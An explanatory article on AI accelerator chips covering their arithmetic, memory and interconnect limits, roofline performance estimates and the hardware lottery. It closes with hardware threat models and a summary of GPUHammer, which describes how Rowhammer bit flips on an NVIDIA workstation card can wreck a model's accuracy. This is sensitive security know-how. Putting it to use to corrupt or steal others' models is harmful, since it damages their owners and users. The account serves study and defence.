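# AI chips: how they shape machine learning, how they can be attacked, and how their supply bears on oversight

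## What is an AI chip, and who could attack one?

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor that does the arithmetic of machine learning quickly. Nearly all large AI systems are trained and run on such chips, often on thousands of them in one building. The best-known kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Engineers first designed GPUs to draw images, and the American firm NVIDIA has since adapted them to AI. Google and Amazon design their own AI chips. A large model costs a great deal to train but very little to copy, so researchers now study how to secure the hardware that holds it. Because few firms can make the best chips, governments have begun to treat chip sales as a way to control AI.

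### Why the work is mostly matrix multiplication

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers and produces another list. To get one entry of the new list, it multiplies every incoming number by a learned number of its own, a weight, and adds up the products:

y_j = w_1j·x_1 + w_2j·x_2 + … + w_nj·x_n

Doing this for every entry j is, by definition, multiplying a list by a matrix. A layer with 4,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 16 million weights, and one pass through it takes 16 million multiplications and about as many additions. Between these matrix multiplications, the network performs smaller operations that rescale the numbers or apply a simple nonlinear function to each one. The nonlinear functions are necessary, because a series of matrix multiplications alone would be equivalent to multiplying by a single matrix, but they add little to the total arithmetic.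 This is why Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes matrix multiplication as a fundamental building block of neural networks.

This work suits specialised hardware. The multiplications within a layer do not depend on one another, so thousands of circuits can do them at once. Neural networks can also work with low-precision numbers, so a chip can store each number in 16, 8 or even 4 bits, instead of the 64 used in scientific software, and fit far more arithmetic circuits into the same area of silicon.

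### Training and inference

Training sets the weights. The chip runs a batch of examples forward through the network, and the training program measures the error, which is how far the outputs are from the desired ones. A backward pass, which also consists mostly of matrix products, then goes through the layers in reverse and computes how a small change in each weight would alter the error. The program shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the error and goes on to the next batch. Goldstuck reports in *AWS re:Invent* that the computing takes months for the largest models. Training needs memory for more than the weights, because the chip also has to store intermediate results for the backward pass and, with most methods, running averages for each weight.

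Inference means running the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the chip computes only the forward pass. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) describes the two phases of inference in a chatbot. In prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt, which takes a lot of arithmetic. In decode, it produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, it must read the weights from memory again, along with the KV cache, which stores results from the conversation so far. The arithmetic units can therefore spend much of decode waiting for data.

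Designers now build separate chips for these jobs. *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes two from Google. The training chip, TPU 8t, reaches 12.6 petaFLOP/s with 4-bit numbers (a petaFLOP/s is a thousand trillion arithmetic operations a second). TPU 8i, for serving finished models, reaches only 10.1, but it has a third more main memory, reads it about a third faster and has three times as much memory on the chip itself. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, introduced a more specialised chip, Trainium3SR, on 1 December 2026. According to Hardwareluxx's *Trainium3SR und Trainium4*, it has no separate main memory of the usual kind and reads the weights from memory within the chip, while an ordinary Trainium3 beside it handles the prefill. By AWS's own figures, its model Ergo runs at about 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and at a peak of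 2,200 on the pair.

### From the arithmetic unit to the cluster

An accelerator is built around multiply-accumulators, small circuits that multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) wires thousands of them into a grid called a "systolic array". According to Google Cloud's *TPU architecture*, the chip first loads weights into this grid, then sends the data through it. Each circuit passes its partial sum to a neighbour, so nothing has to go back to memory between steps. In Trillium, the sixth generation, each core has two grids of 256 by 256, or 131,072 multiply-accumulators in total, according to Google Cloud's specifications. Each core also has a vector unit, for operations applied to each number separately, and a scalar unit.

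A GPU divides its arithmetic among many smaller processors, each of which can follow its own path through a program. WhatPSU's *NVIDIA Unveils Next-Generation "Rubin" GPU* lists up to 224 of these processors for NVIDIA's newest chip, with 896 matrix units in total. NVIDIA's specification sheet does not include that count, so it is best treated as approximate.

On-chip memory (SRAM) sits next to the arithmetic units and is very fast but very small. On a GPU, much of it works as a cache, which the hardware fills automatically, while on a TPU the software decides what goes in. TPU 8i has 384 MB of SRAM and 750 times as much main memory (288 GB). The main memory of a data-centre chip is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacks of memory dies beside the processor in the same package. Workstation cards mostly use GDDR, a cheaper graphics memory in separate chips on the circuit board.

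The accelerator needs a host to start its work. The host is an ordinary server processor (CPU) with its own memory. It runs the operating system, sends data to the accelerator and collects the results, usually over a standard link called PCIe, which is much slower than HBM. NVIDIA connects each CPU to two GPUs with its own faster link, but that link carries only 1.8 terabytes a second, while the two GPUs together read their HBM at 38.5 terabytes a second.

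Large models do not fit on one chip, so engineers split them across many chips joined by an interconnect. Google Cloud's *TPU7x (Ironwood)* lists six links for each chip of the current generation, with a combined bandwidth of 1,200 gigabytes a second. The links connect each chip to its nearest neighbours in a three-dimensional grid, so data for a distant chip must pass through the chips in between. Gupta and Mugazambi count up to 16 hops between chips in a 1,024-chip grid of this kind, and up to seven in the layout for TPU 8i. Amazon's current machines use switches that connect every chip to every other.

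A server holds a host and a few accelerators. An Ironwood server has four chips, and a Trainium3 server has four or sixteen, depending on the version, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn3 Architecture*. NVIDIA sells a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as one machine. Google joins up to 9,216 Ironwood chips into a "pod". Traffic leaving the pod uses the data-centre network, which gives each chip 100 gigabits a second, roughly a hundredth of the bandwidth of the interconnect within the pod. Google says a single data-centre network can link more than 134,000 TPU 8t chips.

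### Software, and how customers share a chip

Developers usually write a model in a library such as PyTorch or JAX, and a compiler translates it into instructions for the chip. The driver, a program on the host with the operating system's highest privileges, then reserves accelerator memory for each job, sets which addresses the job may access and places its work in a queue. A flaw in the driver can give one customer access to another's memory. Firmware, the code that runs on small controllers inside the accelerator, starts the chip, loads further code and manages clock speed, voltage and temperature. Because it runs below the host's operating system, even the machine's owner has trouble inspecting it.

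Cloud providers can share one chip among several customers in two ways. With time-slicing, the customers' programs take short turns running, and data from all of them may stay in the chip's memory throughout. With partitioning, the programs run at the same time, each on its own portion of the arithmetic units and memory. NVIDIA's version of partitioning, Multi-Instance GPU, can split a data-centre GPU into up to seven parts.

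Neither applies to Ironwood, which Google rents out in whole hosts of four chips, so two customers never use the same chip at once, though one may use it after another. Most users of AI rent no hardware. They send requests to a provider that runs one copy of a model and processes many people's requests together, so they share a running program as well as a chip. The provider combines requests because the chip can then use each weight it reads from memory for all of them.

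### GPUs, TPUs and other custom chips

A CPU handles almost any task but does matrix arithmetic slowly. Every accelerator gives up some of that range for speed. The GPU is the most general accelerator, though Google's *Ask a Techspert* calls even the GPU an "application-specific" circuit, a label engineers more often reserve for narrower designs. A GPU can run branching programs and unusual operations, and it still offers the 64-bit arithmetic that physical simulations need. But on NVIDIA's current model, Rubin, 64-bit work runs at about one five-hundredth of the 8-bit rate, which strongly suggests that the chip is designed mainly for machine learning.

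TPUs give up more flexibility. Google first designed them for its own voice recognition and translation (Vahdat, 2026, *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*). Google Cloud's *Introduction to Cloud TPU* advises against using them for programs that branch often, need high precision or contain custom operations in the main training loop. They are also a poor fit for data whose dimensions keep changing, because the compiler prepares the program for the shape of the first batch, and recompiling for each new shape is too slow. Some matrix sizes also waste space. On a 128-by-128 grid, the compiler fills any leftover space with zeros, so a matrix 130 columns wide takes up two blocks and wastes nearly half the space in them.

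Amazon's Trainium3 is a custom chip with a similar purpose, and AWS lists no 64-bit rate for it. Its buyers also give up software built on CUDA, the NVIDIA programming platform that much of the industry uses. Goldstuck counts CUDA among NVIDIA's greatest commercial advantages. AWS offers its own set of tools, Neuron, which it says runs existing PyTorch and JAX code unchanged.

The table gives one current product of each kind, with figures from NVIDIA, Google Cloud and AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025).

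| Chip | Kind | Peak 8-bit rate | Main memory | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Rubin | GPU | 17.5 petaFLOP/s | 288 GB HBM4 | 19.2 TB/s |
| Google Ironwood | TPU | 4.6 petaFLOP/s | 192 GiB HBM | 7.4 TB/s |
| Amazon Trainium3 | Other custom chip | 2.5 petaFLOP/s | 144 GB HBM3e | 4.9 TB/s |

These are sellers' peak rates, and real programs run below them. Press comparisons also need care. Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* compares 50 petaFLOP/s for Rubin with about 20 for TPU 8i Max, a forthcoming Google chip. The 50 is for 4-bit numbers and assumes that the chip can skip part of the work where weights are zero; without that assumption, NVIDIA lists 35. The article also gives Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes a second, but NVIDIA now lists 19.2. AWS began offering servers with Rubin chips on 1 December 2026. Google still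 marked all four of its eighth-generation TPUs "coming soon" in mid-November, and Amazon expects Trainium4 in the second half of 2027.

### Four positions for an attacker

Security engineers want a system to have three properties: confidentiality (outsiders cannot read what it holds), integrity (nobody can alter its data or results unnoticed), and availability (it works when its users need it). On an accelerator, the data to protect are the model's weights, the training data, the users' prompts and the model's answers. How much of this an attacker can reach depends on their starting position, which is defined by their access, whatever their motive. An intruder who steals an administrator's password, for example, attacks from the operator's position.

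**A co-tenant** is another customer or program on the same chip or server, with an ordinary account and no special rights. The victim's work can leave traces in shared memory, caches and power use, and a co-tenant may use them to infer a model's design or pieces of its users' text. A co-tenant that can corrupt the victim's memory may spoil the model's answers by changing a few bits in its weights, while the model appears to run normally. Denying service takes less skill, because a program that crashes or uses too many resources can slow or stop the chip for everyone on it. Renting whole machines costs more but removes most of this exposure, although it doesn't protect users from one another when their requests pass through the same copy of a model.

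**The machine's operator** controls the host, the driver, the network and the power switch. Encrypting the disks and cables gives little protection against the operator, because a computer normally has to decrypt data in memory before it can process them, as Kumari explains in *TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. An operator can therefore copy weights and read prompts, or swap in a cheaper or altered model without telling the customer. Cloud providers say they can restrict their own access. Dotson reports that AWS describes Nitro, the hardware that handles networking and security for its servers, as closed even to Amazon employees, and Google intends its TPU 8tx to protect data and weights during processing. Both are sellers' descriptions of their own products. No such design protects availability, because the operator can always turn the machine off.

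The operator need not be a cloud company. Vahdat writes that Google now also lets customers install TPUs in their own data centres. A developer who licenses a model to such a customer has to worry about the customer's staff, because the customer runs the machines. When a government wants a chip to report its location or activity, the potential attacker is the chip's owner, who controls the machine that must send the report.

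**Someone with physical access** may be a technician, a burglar or the owner. Data is easier to reach the farther it is from the arithmetic units. HBM sits inside the processor's package, where its wiring is hard to reach, but GDDR chips, the host's memory modules and network cables can be reached with ordinary laboratory tools. An attacker who probes the right wires can read data in transit or feed in false data. Briefly disturbing the supply voltage can make a chip miscalculate or skip a security check, and unplugging the machine makes it unavailable. Someone who steals an accelerator gets valuable hardware but not the model, because HBM loses its contents soon after the power goes off. To get the model, the thief would also have to take the disks and be able to read them.

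**Someone in the supply chain** could tamper with a chip before the buyer receives it, during design, manufacture, firmware development or shipping. A hidden circuit or altered firmware could leak encryption keys, falsify results when a certain input arrives, or shut the chip down on command. Buyers can check very little of this. NVIDIA counts 1,296 of its own and memory chips in a single 72-GPU rack, and AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, says his company installs an AI chip every 14 seconds. One change to a design or a firmware release can reach every customer, and firmware updates give the attacker further opportunities for years after delivery. Sabotage would also be hard to distinguish from ordinary manufacturing defects, which can produce wrong results without raising an error.

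An attacker may also move from one position to another. A co-tenant who finds a serious flaw in the driver can take over the host, and then has the operator's powers over every other customer on it.

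## How does the hardware decide what a model can do?

A short calculation using two figures from a chip's data sheet, its peak arithmetic rate and its memory bandwidth, gives a rough estimate of how fast the chip can run a given model. The estimate explains how a chip can be good at generating text but poor at training, and why developers now design models around the chips they can get.

### The roofline model

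A chip has to fetch numbers from memory before it can multiply them. It can do both at once, multiplying one set while the next arrives, so the slower of the two activities sets the pace. Suppose a program performs F floating-point operations and moves Q bytes between the chip and its main memory. On a chip with peak rate P and memory bandwidth B, the arithmetic takes at least F/P seconds and the memory traffic at least Q/B. With perfect overlap, the program finishes in whichever time is longer. Dividing F by that time gives the formula that Williams, Waterman and Patterson, in *Roofline* (2009), proposed:

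attainable FLOP/s = min(P, B × F/Q)

The ratio F/Q, operations per byte moved, is the program's arithmetic intensity. Williams and colleagues preferred "operational intensity" because earlier writers had counted traffic to the cache instead of main memory, but AI engineers mostly use the older name. A graph of attainable speed against intensity rises in a straight line to the chip's peak and then runs flat, like a roof. The corner, at an intensity of P/B, is the ridge point. Programs to the left are memory-bound, and programs to the right are compute-bound.

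One example compares two AMD server processors. The older could do 17.6 billion FLOP/s and read 15 gigabytes a second from memory, so its ridge point was about 1 FLOP per byte. Its successor could do slightly more than four times as many FLOP/s with the same memory bandwidth, which raised the ridge point to 4.4. A program with an intensity of 1 or less ran no faster on the newer processor.

### One token on an H100

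The H100 is a data-centre GPU that NVIDIA introduced in 2022. NVIDIA's data sheet lists its 8-bit rate as 3,958 trillion FLOP/s, but this figure assumes sparsity, the skipping of zero weights. Without sparsity, the peak is half that, or 1,979 trillion FLOP/s. The memory bandwidth is 3.35 terabytes a second, so the ridge point is about 590 FLOP per byte.

Now take a language model with 70 billion weights, or parameters, stored at one byte each. It fills 70 of the chip's 80 gigabytes. To generate one token for one user, the chip has to read every weight once:

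70 GB ÷ 3.35 TB/s ≈ 21 ms

Each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so the arithmetic comes to 140 billion FLOP:

140 billion FLOP ÷ 1,979 trillion FLOP/s ≈ 0.07 ms

Reading data from memory takes about 300 times as long as computing with it. The intensity is 2 FLOP per byte, far below the ridge point, so the chip can reach only a third of one percent of its peak arithmetic rate. It generates at most 48 tokens a second, and doubling the number of arithmetic circuits would not raise that limit.

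Real programs are slower still. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on four NVIDIA GPUs, each handling one request at a time. With one of these models, an L4 (a cheap card with slow memory) reached about 81% of its peak bandwidth, while an H100 reached 27%. Chen attributes the difference to the host processor, which has to start each of the many small operations on the GPU and takes just as long to do so when the memory is faster. When Chen recorded the whole sequence of operations and let the GPU replay it, the H100 sped up by 26% and the L4 by 3%. This only partly supports the explanation, because the H100 still took 11.8 ms per token, more than twice what its memory bandwidth alone would require. Fixed delays should matter less for a 70-billion-parameter model, which has far more data to read per operation, but 21 ms is still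 only a lower limit.

### Serving many requests at once

When a provider batches requests, reading the weights still takes 21 ms in total, while the arithmetic takes 0.07 ms per request, so the two times are equal at about 295 requests. The economic reason for batching is that the chip would then produce about 14,000 tokens a second instead of 48, with no user waiting longer.

The KV cache, or attention cache, limits the batch size. It holds results from attention, the step in which a model relates the current token to all the earlier ones. Each conversation has its own cache, so the chip cannot spread the cost of reading it over the batch as it does with the weights. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reports that the cache for Qwen-2.5 72B, a model close to the one in this example, takes 328 kilobytes per token at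 16 bits per number. A conversation of 8,192 tokens then needs 2.7 gigabytes. The H100 has 10 gigabytes left after loading the weights, which is room for three such conversations, far fewer than 295.

More memory would help only up to a point. As the batch grows, the chip spends most of its time reading caches, and the intensity, counting only the arithmetic on the weights, levels off at about 52 FLOP per byte. That is less than a tenth of the H100's ridge point, so with conversations this long the chip stays memory-bound at any batch size. With very short conversations, batching works almost as well as in the simple calculation.

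According to *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026), the H100's main 16-bit matrix instruction always works on blocks of 64 rows. A batch of fewer than 64 requests leaves some rows in each block empty, but the chip still does the arithmetic for them.

### The same model on an H20

NVIDIA designed the H20 for China, to comply with US export rules. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Readies New AI and HPC GPUs for China Market* published the chip's specifications from a leaked slide and warned that they were unofficial. The slide listed 296 trillion 8-bit FLOP/s, 4.0 terabytes a second of memory bandwidth and 96 gigabytes of memory. *Think Before You Grid-Search* (Liu, 2026) uses the same values and reports tests in which a working H20 cluster reached 89% of the arithmetic peak and 81% of the bandwidth, so the slide seems to have been right.

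The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed and 19% more memory bandwidth. To generate each token for one user, it takes 17.5 ms to read the 70-billion-parameter model and 0.47 ms to do the arithmetic. Because reading takes most of the time, the H20 generates text about a fifth faster than the H100. SemiAnalysis' *Nvidia's New China AI Chips Circumvent US Restrictions* likewise claimed that it is over 20% faster at inference. With short conversations, the H20 stays ahead until the batch reaches about 44 requests. With conversations of 8,192 tokens, it has enough memory for nine at once, compared with three on the H100. That advantage shrinks when operators split the model over a server of eight chips, which has room for about 260 conversations with H20s and 210 with H100s.

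The result reverses for work to the right of both ridge points, such as reading a long prompt, because the chip processes thousands of tokens for each pass over the weights. Liu calculates that 16 H20s running at half their peak would need at least 256 ms to process an 8,192-token prompt for a large DeepSeek model, and 16 H100s about 38 ms. The US export score, TPP, measures arithmetic but not memory bandwidth, so it is a fair guide to performance on this kind of work but a poor one for text generation.

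The table shows the same calculation for four other chips. The last column is the batch size at which arithmetic takes as long as reading the weights, ignoring the attention cache.

| Chip | Peak 8-bit rate (trillion FLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Ridge point (FLOP per byte) | Time to read 70 GB | Break-even batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | 1,979 | 3.35 | 591 | 20.9 ms | 295 |
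| NVIDIA H200 | 1,979 | 4.8 | 412 | 14.6 ms | 206 |
| NVIDIA H20 | 296 | 4.0 | 74 | 17.5 ms | 37 |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 17,500 | 19.2 | 911 | 3.6 ms | 456 |
| Google Ironwood | 4,600 | 7.4 | 622 | 9.5 ms | 311 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,500 | 4.9 | 510 | 14.3 ms | 255 |

The H200 is an H100 with better memory and the same arithmetic throughput. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes this upgrade as aimed at text generation. Rubin, by contrast, reads memory almost six times as fast as the H100 but has almost nine times the arithmetic throughput, so it needs larger batches to keep its circuits busy.

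### The cost of training

In the forward pass, each weight costs 2 FLOP per token, as in inference. The backward pass needs two further matrix products of the same size in each layer. One works out how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that the calculation can continue to the layer before, and the other how it depends on the weights. That adds 4 FLOP, which gives the usual rule:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

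Zhao and colleagues' figures roughly match the rule of 6 FLOP per parameter per training token. They count 2,448 billion FLOP per token for a model with 405 billion parameters, or 6.04 per parameter. The ratio is 5.5 for Qwen's 72-billion-parameter model and 6.8 for DeepSeek-V3, counting only the 37 billion parameters it uses on each token. DeepSeek-V3's ratio is probably higher because the count includes attention, which the rule ignores. The rule is accurate to within 10 or 15%, which is close enough for planning a training run or checking whether a model is near a legal compute threshold.

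Training is mostly compute-bound because each batch is very large. DeepSeek's reported speeds imply that V3 processed about 63 million tokens in each training step. It trained on 2,048 H800s, an earlier NVIDIA chip for China with the H100's arithmetic speed but slower links between chips. At 272.8 billion tokens a day, a trillion tokens took 3.7 days, or about 7,500 chip-days. Each chip averaged 385 trillion FLOP/s, 39% of its 16-bit peak.

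At that rate, training the 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier example on a trillion tokens, which requires 4.2 × 10²³ FLOP, would take about 12,600 chip-days, or six days on 2,048 chips. H20s running at the same share of their peak would need 84,000 chip-days, or 41 days on the same number of chips. The real gap might be somewhat smaller, since the H20's slower arithmetic units would spend less time idle while data arrives from memory and other chips, but the H20s would still be several times slower.

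### Fewer bits per number

A floating-point number has a sign, an exponent that sets its scale and a fraction that sets its exact value within that scale. Shorter numbers make room for more arithmetic circuits and leave the chip fewer bytes to store and move. The H100 does about 990 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and twice as many with 8-bit ones. But shorter numbers have to be rounded more coarsely. One common 8-bit format has three bits for the fraction, so it can represent only eight values between 1 and 2, and a single rounding can be off by about 6%. A 4-bit number has only 16 possible values in total. Coarse rounding also makes it harder to get identical results from different chips.

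Engineers limit the damage by giving each small block of numbers its own scale factor, so that the few available values cover the range of numbers in that block. DeepSeek trained V3 largely in 8 bits, with one scale factor for every 128 of the numbers passing between layers and one for each 128-by-128 block of weights. In trials on models of 16 and 230 billion parameters, accuracy stayed within 0.25% of 16-bit training. DeepSeek did not train the full 671-billion-parameter model both ways because that would have cost far too much, so the figure is an extrapolation for V3 itself. The H800 was poorly suited to this method because its matrix units keep only 13 fraction bits when they add up 8-bit products, and partial results had to travel to other circuits for scaling, which took time. Zhao and colleagues asked chip makers for more precise addition and built-in scaling, and noted that NVIDIA's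 next generation, Blackwell, already had built-in scaling.

At 4 bits, the example model takes up 35 gigabytes. An H100 could read it in about 10 ms and would have room for 16 long conversations instead of three. But SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H200 SXM* lists no 4-bit floating-point arithmetic for the H100 or H200, so these chips have to expand 4-bit weights before multiplying them, and the smaller format speeds up only the reading. How much time it saves also depends on the software. In Chen's tests on the L4, a 7-billion-parameter model took 62.3 ms per token at 16 bits. Three methods of storing it in 4 bits all cut the bytes to roughly a quarter, but they took 59.4, 45.2 and 17.4 ms per token, so only the last came near the expected fourfold speedup.

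Such low precision is still used mostly for inference, because training changes each weight by tiny amounts and a coarse format would round many of those changes away.

### Links between chips, and mixtures of experts

When a model spans several chips, the interconnect becomes a third limit, alongside arithmetic and memory. If each chip holds a slice of every matrix, the chips have to combine their partial results twice in each layer. In Liu's example, a 61-layer DeepSeek model runs on 16 H20s and needs 122 exchanges per token. At about 33 microseconds each, the exchanges take about 4 ms, while reading the weights for a single user takes only 0.6 ms. Adding chips would shorten the reading time but not the exchange time. Liu attributes most of the 33 microseconds to the software that starts each exchange, so faster cables alone would not help much either.

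DeepSeek avoided this method when it trained V3 because NVIDIA had slowed the H800's links within a server from 900 to 400 gigabytes a second to satisfy US rules. Instead, DeepSeek placed successive layers on different chips and passed the data from one chip to the next. This needs less communication, but chips wait at the start and end of each step. During V3's training, they spent 2.1 of every 19.9 seconds waiting.

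Slow links and scarce arithmetic also favour some kinds of model, such as mixtures of experts. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. V3 has 671 billion parameters, but each token uses only 37 billion of them because it passes through 8 of the 256 experts in a layer, plus one that all tokens share. Training took about 250 billion FLOP per token, a tenth of what the 405-billion-parameter model needed. Zhao and colleagues say such models perform as well as dense ones or better, but this is the developer's own assessment.

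The saving is only in arithmetic, because the memory still has to hold every expert. At one byte per weight, V3 needs at least nine H100s just to hold its weights. Batching also works less well, because different tokens go to different experts. Liu calculates that a batch of 64 tokens uses about 87% of the experts in a layer, so the chips read nearly the whole model while doing the arithmetic of a much smaller one. To keep the arithmetic circuits fully busy, the batch would have to be about 18 times larger than for a dense model.

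The tokens must also travel to their experts and back. Zhao and colleagues calculate how long this takes if each chip holds one expert and handles 32 tokens at a time, over a network link of 50 gigabytes a second. The transfers take 121 microseconds and happen twice per layer in their schedule, which adds up to 14.8 ms over 61 layers. V3 could then generate no more than 67 tokens a second for each user, however fast the chips were. With the 900-gigabyte links inside one of NVIDIA's 72-GPU racks, the same calculation gives about 1,200. They had not tested either figure, and both assume ideal conditions, but the 18-fold difference comes entirely from the links.

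DeepSeek changed its model's behaviour to suit its network. Its chips could exchange data about four times as fast within a server as between servers, so DeepSeek grouped the experts by server and restricted the router to choosing each token's eight experts from at most four servers. A token crosses the slow network once per server and then spreads over the fast links inside. If the best eight experts for a token are on five servers, the router has to choose a different set.

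V3 also compresses its attention cache to 70 kilobytes per token, less than a quarter of Qwen's, which eases the memory limit. How much this helps depends on how engineers divide the work among the chips. If they split every matrix across 16 H20s, each chip must keep a full copy of the compressed cache, and Liu finds that only about 70 conversations of 8,192 tokens fit in memory. About 644 fit if engineers divide the conversations among the chips instead.

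### The hardware lottery

DeepSeek's choices are an example of a broader pattern. Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that a research idea can win because it suits the available hardware and software, even when it is no better than its rivals. Her main example is the neural network. Researchers had most of the necessary algorithms by the late 1980s, but the processors of the time were poor at large matrix multiplications, and the field largely passed neural networks over for another two decades. They took off when researchers turned to GPUs. In 2012, a Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that recognised cats. A year later, another team did the same with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

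Hooker also thought that specialised chips would make unusual ideas harder to pursue. She cites capsule networks, an image-recognition design from 2017 that ran tolerably on ordinary processors and very badly on GPUs and TPUs. She also cites pruning, in which engineers delete individual weights that contribute little. This shrinks a model, but chips built for full matrices gain little speed from zeros scattered at random. She predicted that hardware would catch up within a few generations, and so far it has partly done so. The H100 doubles its arithmetic rate for sparse matrices, but only if two weights in every group of four are zero, so researchers have had to fit their pruning to that pattern.

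Hooker argues that chips shape the designs researchers choose. The DeepSeek paper directly supports this, since the designers themselves explain which parts of the model they owe to which limits of the chip. Her bolder claim, that better ideas lose as a result, is much harder to show because, as she admits, nobody can rerun history with different hardware. DeepSeek does offer one small example, though it involves a number format rather than a rival theory of machine learning. Its engineers devised a logarithmic format for sending data between chips, and in tests on models of about 7 billion parameters it gave better accuracy than the standard 8-bit formats. They dropped it because converting numbers to and from the format on their GPUs could have added 50 to 100% to the communication overhead.

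*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) gives a more ambitious but less convincing example. It suggests that the field may be concentrating on transformers, the design behind most current language models, because chips suit them, and neglecting text diffusion, which produces a whole passage at once and refines it over several rounds. But according to the roofline model, text diffusion should use a modern chip's arithmetic far better than a transformer that writes one token at a time, because a diffusion model works on many tokens each time it reads its weights. If researchers have neglected text diffusion, poor use of the chip's arithmetic is unlikely to be the reason. The transformer's advantage is in training, where it handles all the tokens of a text in parallel and keeps the chip busy, and a design's running speed matters only if it trains well.

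Models also influence chip design. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) urges researchers to create a market for hardware that is not yet widely available by writing algorithms for it. Chip makers have responded to transformers with the H200's extra bandwidth and Trainium3SR's on-chip storage for the weights. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) calls the standard combination of huge arithmetic rates and stacks of HBM "a mismatch" for generating text. It recommends work on denser memory, computing close to the memory, stacking chips vertically and links with shorter delays.

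Most alternatives to the GPU have so far differed from it less than their makers advertise. Ironwood and Trainium3 have ridge points within about 15% of the H100's, so a model that wastes arithmetic capacity on one will waste it on all three. Software narrows the choice further. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* says that GPUs still dominate for reasons that are "as much ecosystem as architecture". Hooker estimated that a new chip takes $30 million to $80 million and two to three years to develop, and noted that it pays off only if people use it for more than three years. Few companies will take that risk for an unproven idea, so a new kind of model usually has to succeed first on chips designed for the old kind.

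## Can one program corrupt another's model through the chip's memory?

One program can corrupt another's model on some NVIDIA workstation cards. A program with no special rights can flip bits in memory it has no permission to write to, just by reading its own memory very fast. Engineers first described this fault, called Rowhammer, in ordinary computer memory in 2014, and a group at the University of Toronto produced it in the memory of an NVIDIA GPU in 2025. Since then, researchers have used it to ruin models, copy secret keys and weights, and take over the host computer.

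### How reading one row disturbs another

GDDR, HBM and the host's main memory are all forms of DRAM, which stores each bit as electrical charge in a cell. The cells form rows of one or two kilobytes, and thousands of rows form a bank. To read even one byte, the memory must activate the whole row, which means copying it into the bank's buffer. Each activation makes a little charge leak from cells in nearby rows. One activation does no harm, but thousands in quick succession can change a nearby cell's charge enough that its bit is read wrongly. Some cells represent a 1 by being charged and others by being empty, so a leak can turn a 1 into a 0 or a 0 into a 1. The attacking program never accesses the row it corrupts, so the permission checks that separate one customer's data from another's don't stop it.

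Cells leak charge even without an attack, so the hardware refreshes every row many times a second, restoring its full charge. An attacker has to reach the damaging number of activations before the next refresh. In *GPUHammer*, Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025) studied the RTX A6000, a workstation card with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. They found that it refreshes each row about every 22 milliseconds and that its most sensitive cells flipped after about 12,300 activations. They cite thresholds of 139,000 for DDR3, an old type of computer memory, and 10,000 for its successor, DDR4. Smaller cells are easier to disturb, so the problem has grown as manufacturers have packed memory more densely.

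Newer memory chips have a defence called Target Row Refresh. A circuit inside the memory tracks rows that programs activate unusually often and refreshes their neighbours early. But it can track only a limited number of rows, and attackers have repeatedly found ways around it.

Error-correcting code (ECC) acts after bits have flipped. It stores check bits calculated from the data, and engineers choose the code so that any two valid combinations of data and check bits differ in at least four bits. If one bit flips, the result differs from the original in one bit and from every other valid combination in at least three, so the hardware can restore the original. Two flips can leave the result equally close to several valid combinations, so the hardware can only report an error. After three flips, the result may be one bit away from a valid but wrong combination. The hardware then changes that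 fourth bit and passes on bad data as corrected.

### One flipped bit in a weight

A common 16-bit floating-point format has one sign bit, five exponent bits and ten fraction bits. If E is the whole number that the exponent bits spell out, and F the one that the fraction bits spell out, the value is normally

±(1 + F/1024) × 2^(E − 15)

A weight of 0.5 has F = 0 and E = 14, or 01110 in binary. Flipping the first exponent bit changes E to 11110, or 30, and the weight becomes 2^15 = 32,768. Flipping the last fraction bit changes the weight to about 0.5005, which makes almost no difference to the model.

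Most trained weights are smaller than 1, so their first exponent bit is 0, and flipping it to 1 multiplies the weight by 65,536. The product of that weight then far outweighs the thousands of others in the same sum, and later layers spread the error. An attacker needs a weak memory cell that flips from 0 to 1 and stores the first exponent bit of a weight.

The damage also depends on the number format. Many language models use bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight exponent bits, in which the same flip turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10^38. A weight stored as an 8-bit integer is safer, because no flip can take it outside the format's small range. But blocks of such weights share a scale factor, and a flip in that factor would alter every weight in the block.

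### Eight flips on an A6000

GPUHammer tested four memory banks on each of three NVIDIA GPUs with ECC off, hammering each bank for about 30 hours. It found eight bit flips on the A6000, with at least one in every bank tested. It found none on an RTX 3080 laptop GPU, which has GDDR6 memory like the A6000, or on an A100, a data-centre chip with HBM.

A single bit flip was enough to ruin a model. In the team's test, an attacker and a victim took turns on the same A6000, and the victim ran five image-recognition models with 16-bit weights. The team tried four flips, each changing a 0 to a 1. It made 50 attempts per flip on each model, hitting a different weight each time, and recorded the worst result. Two of the flips hit the first exponent bit, and either one cut the models' average accuracy from 71% to about 0.1%, which is what random guessing would score with 1,000 image categories. The most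 accurate model, ResNet50, fell from 80% to 0.08% with one and 0.02% with the other. The remaining two flips hit fraction bits and changed no model's accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

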